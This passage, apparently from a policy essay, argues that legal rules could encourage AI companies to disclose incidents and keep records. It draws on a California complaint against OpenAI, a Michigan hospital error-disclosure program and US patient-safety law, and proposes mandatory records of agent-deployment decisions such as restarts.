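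AI companies could easily adopt the same habit. OpenAI published long reports about the Hugging Face breach, and in its complaint California dismissed the company's statements as self-serving. Lawyers at other companies may conclude that openness has little benefit. But withholding information did not protect OpenAI either, because its limited answers to the state's subpoenas became part of the complaint.

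Admitting errors doesn't always lead to more lawsuits. The University of Michigan's hospitals began telling patients about medical errors and offering compensation when the hospitals were at fault. Kachalia and colleagues reported in 2010 that lawsuits fell from 2.13 to 0.75 per 100,000 patient visits and other contacts. Malpractice claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan, so the program may not explain the whole drop.

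A law can protect a review without hiding the facts. Since 2005, US law has kept certain analyses of patient safety out of most court cases, while leaving the patient's medical record available. An equivalent law for agent deployments would protect a later discussion of why staff let a run continue, but not the record they made when they decided. Staff might then stop recording such decisions. The EU's presumption against companies that withhold evidence would not solve this, since it concerns evidence they already have. Lawmakers would have to require companies to record decisions such as restarts, and penalize them when the record is missing.
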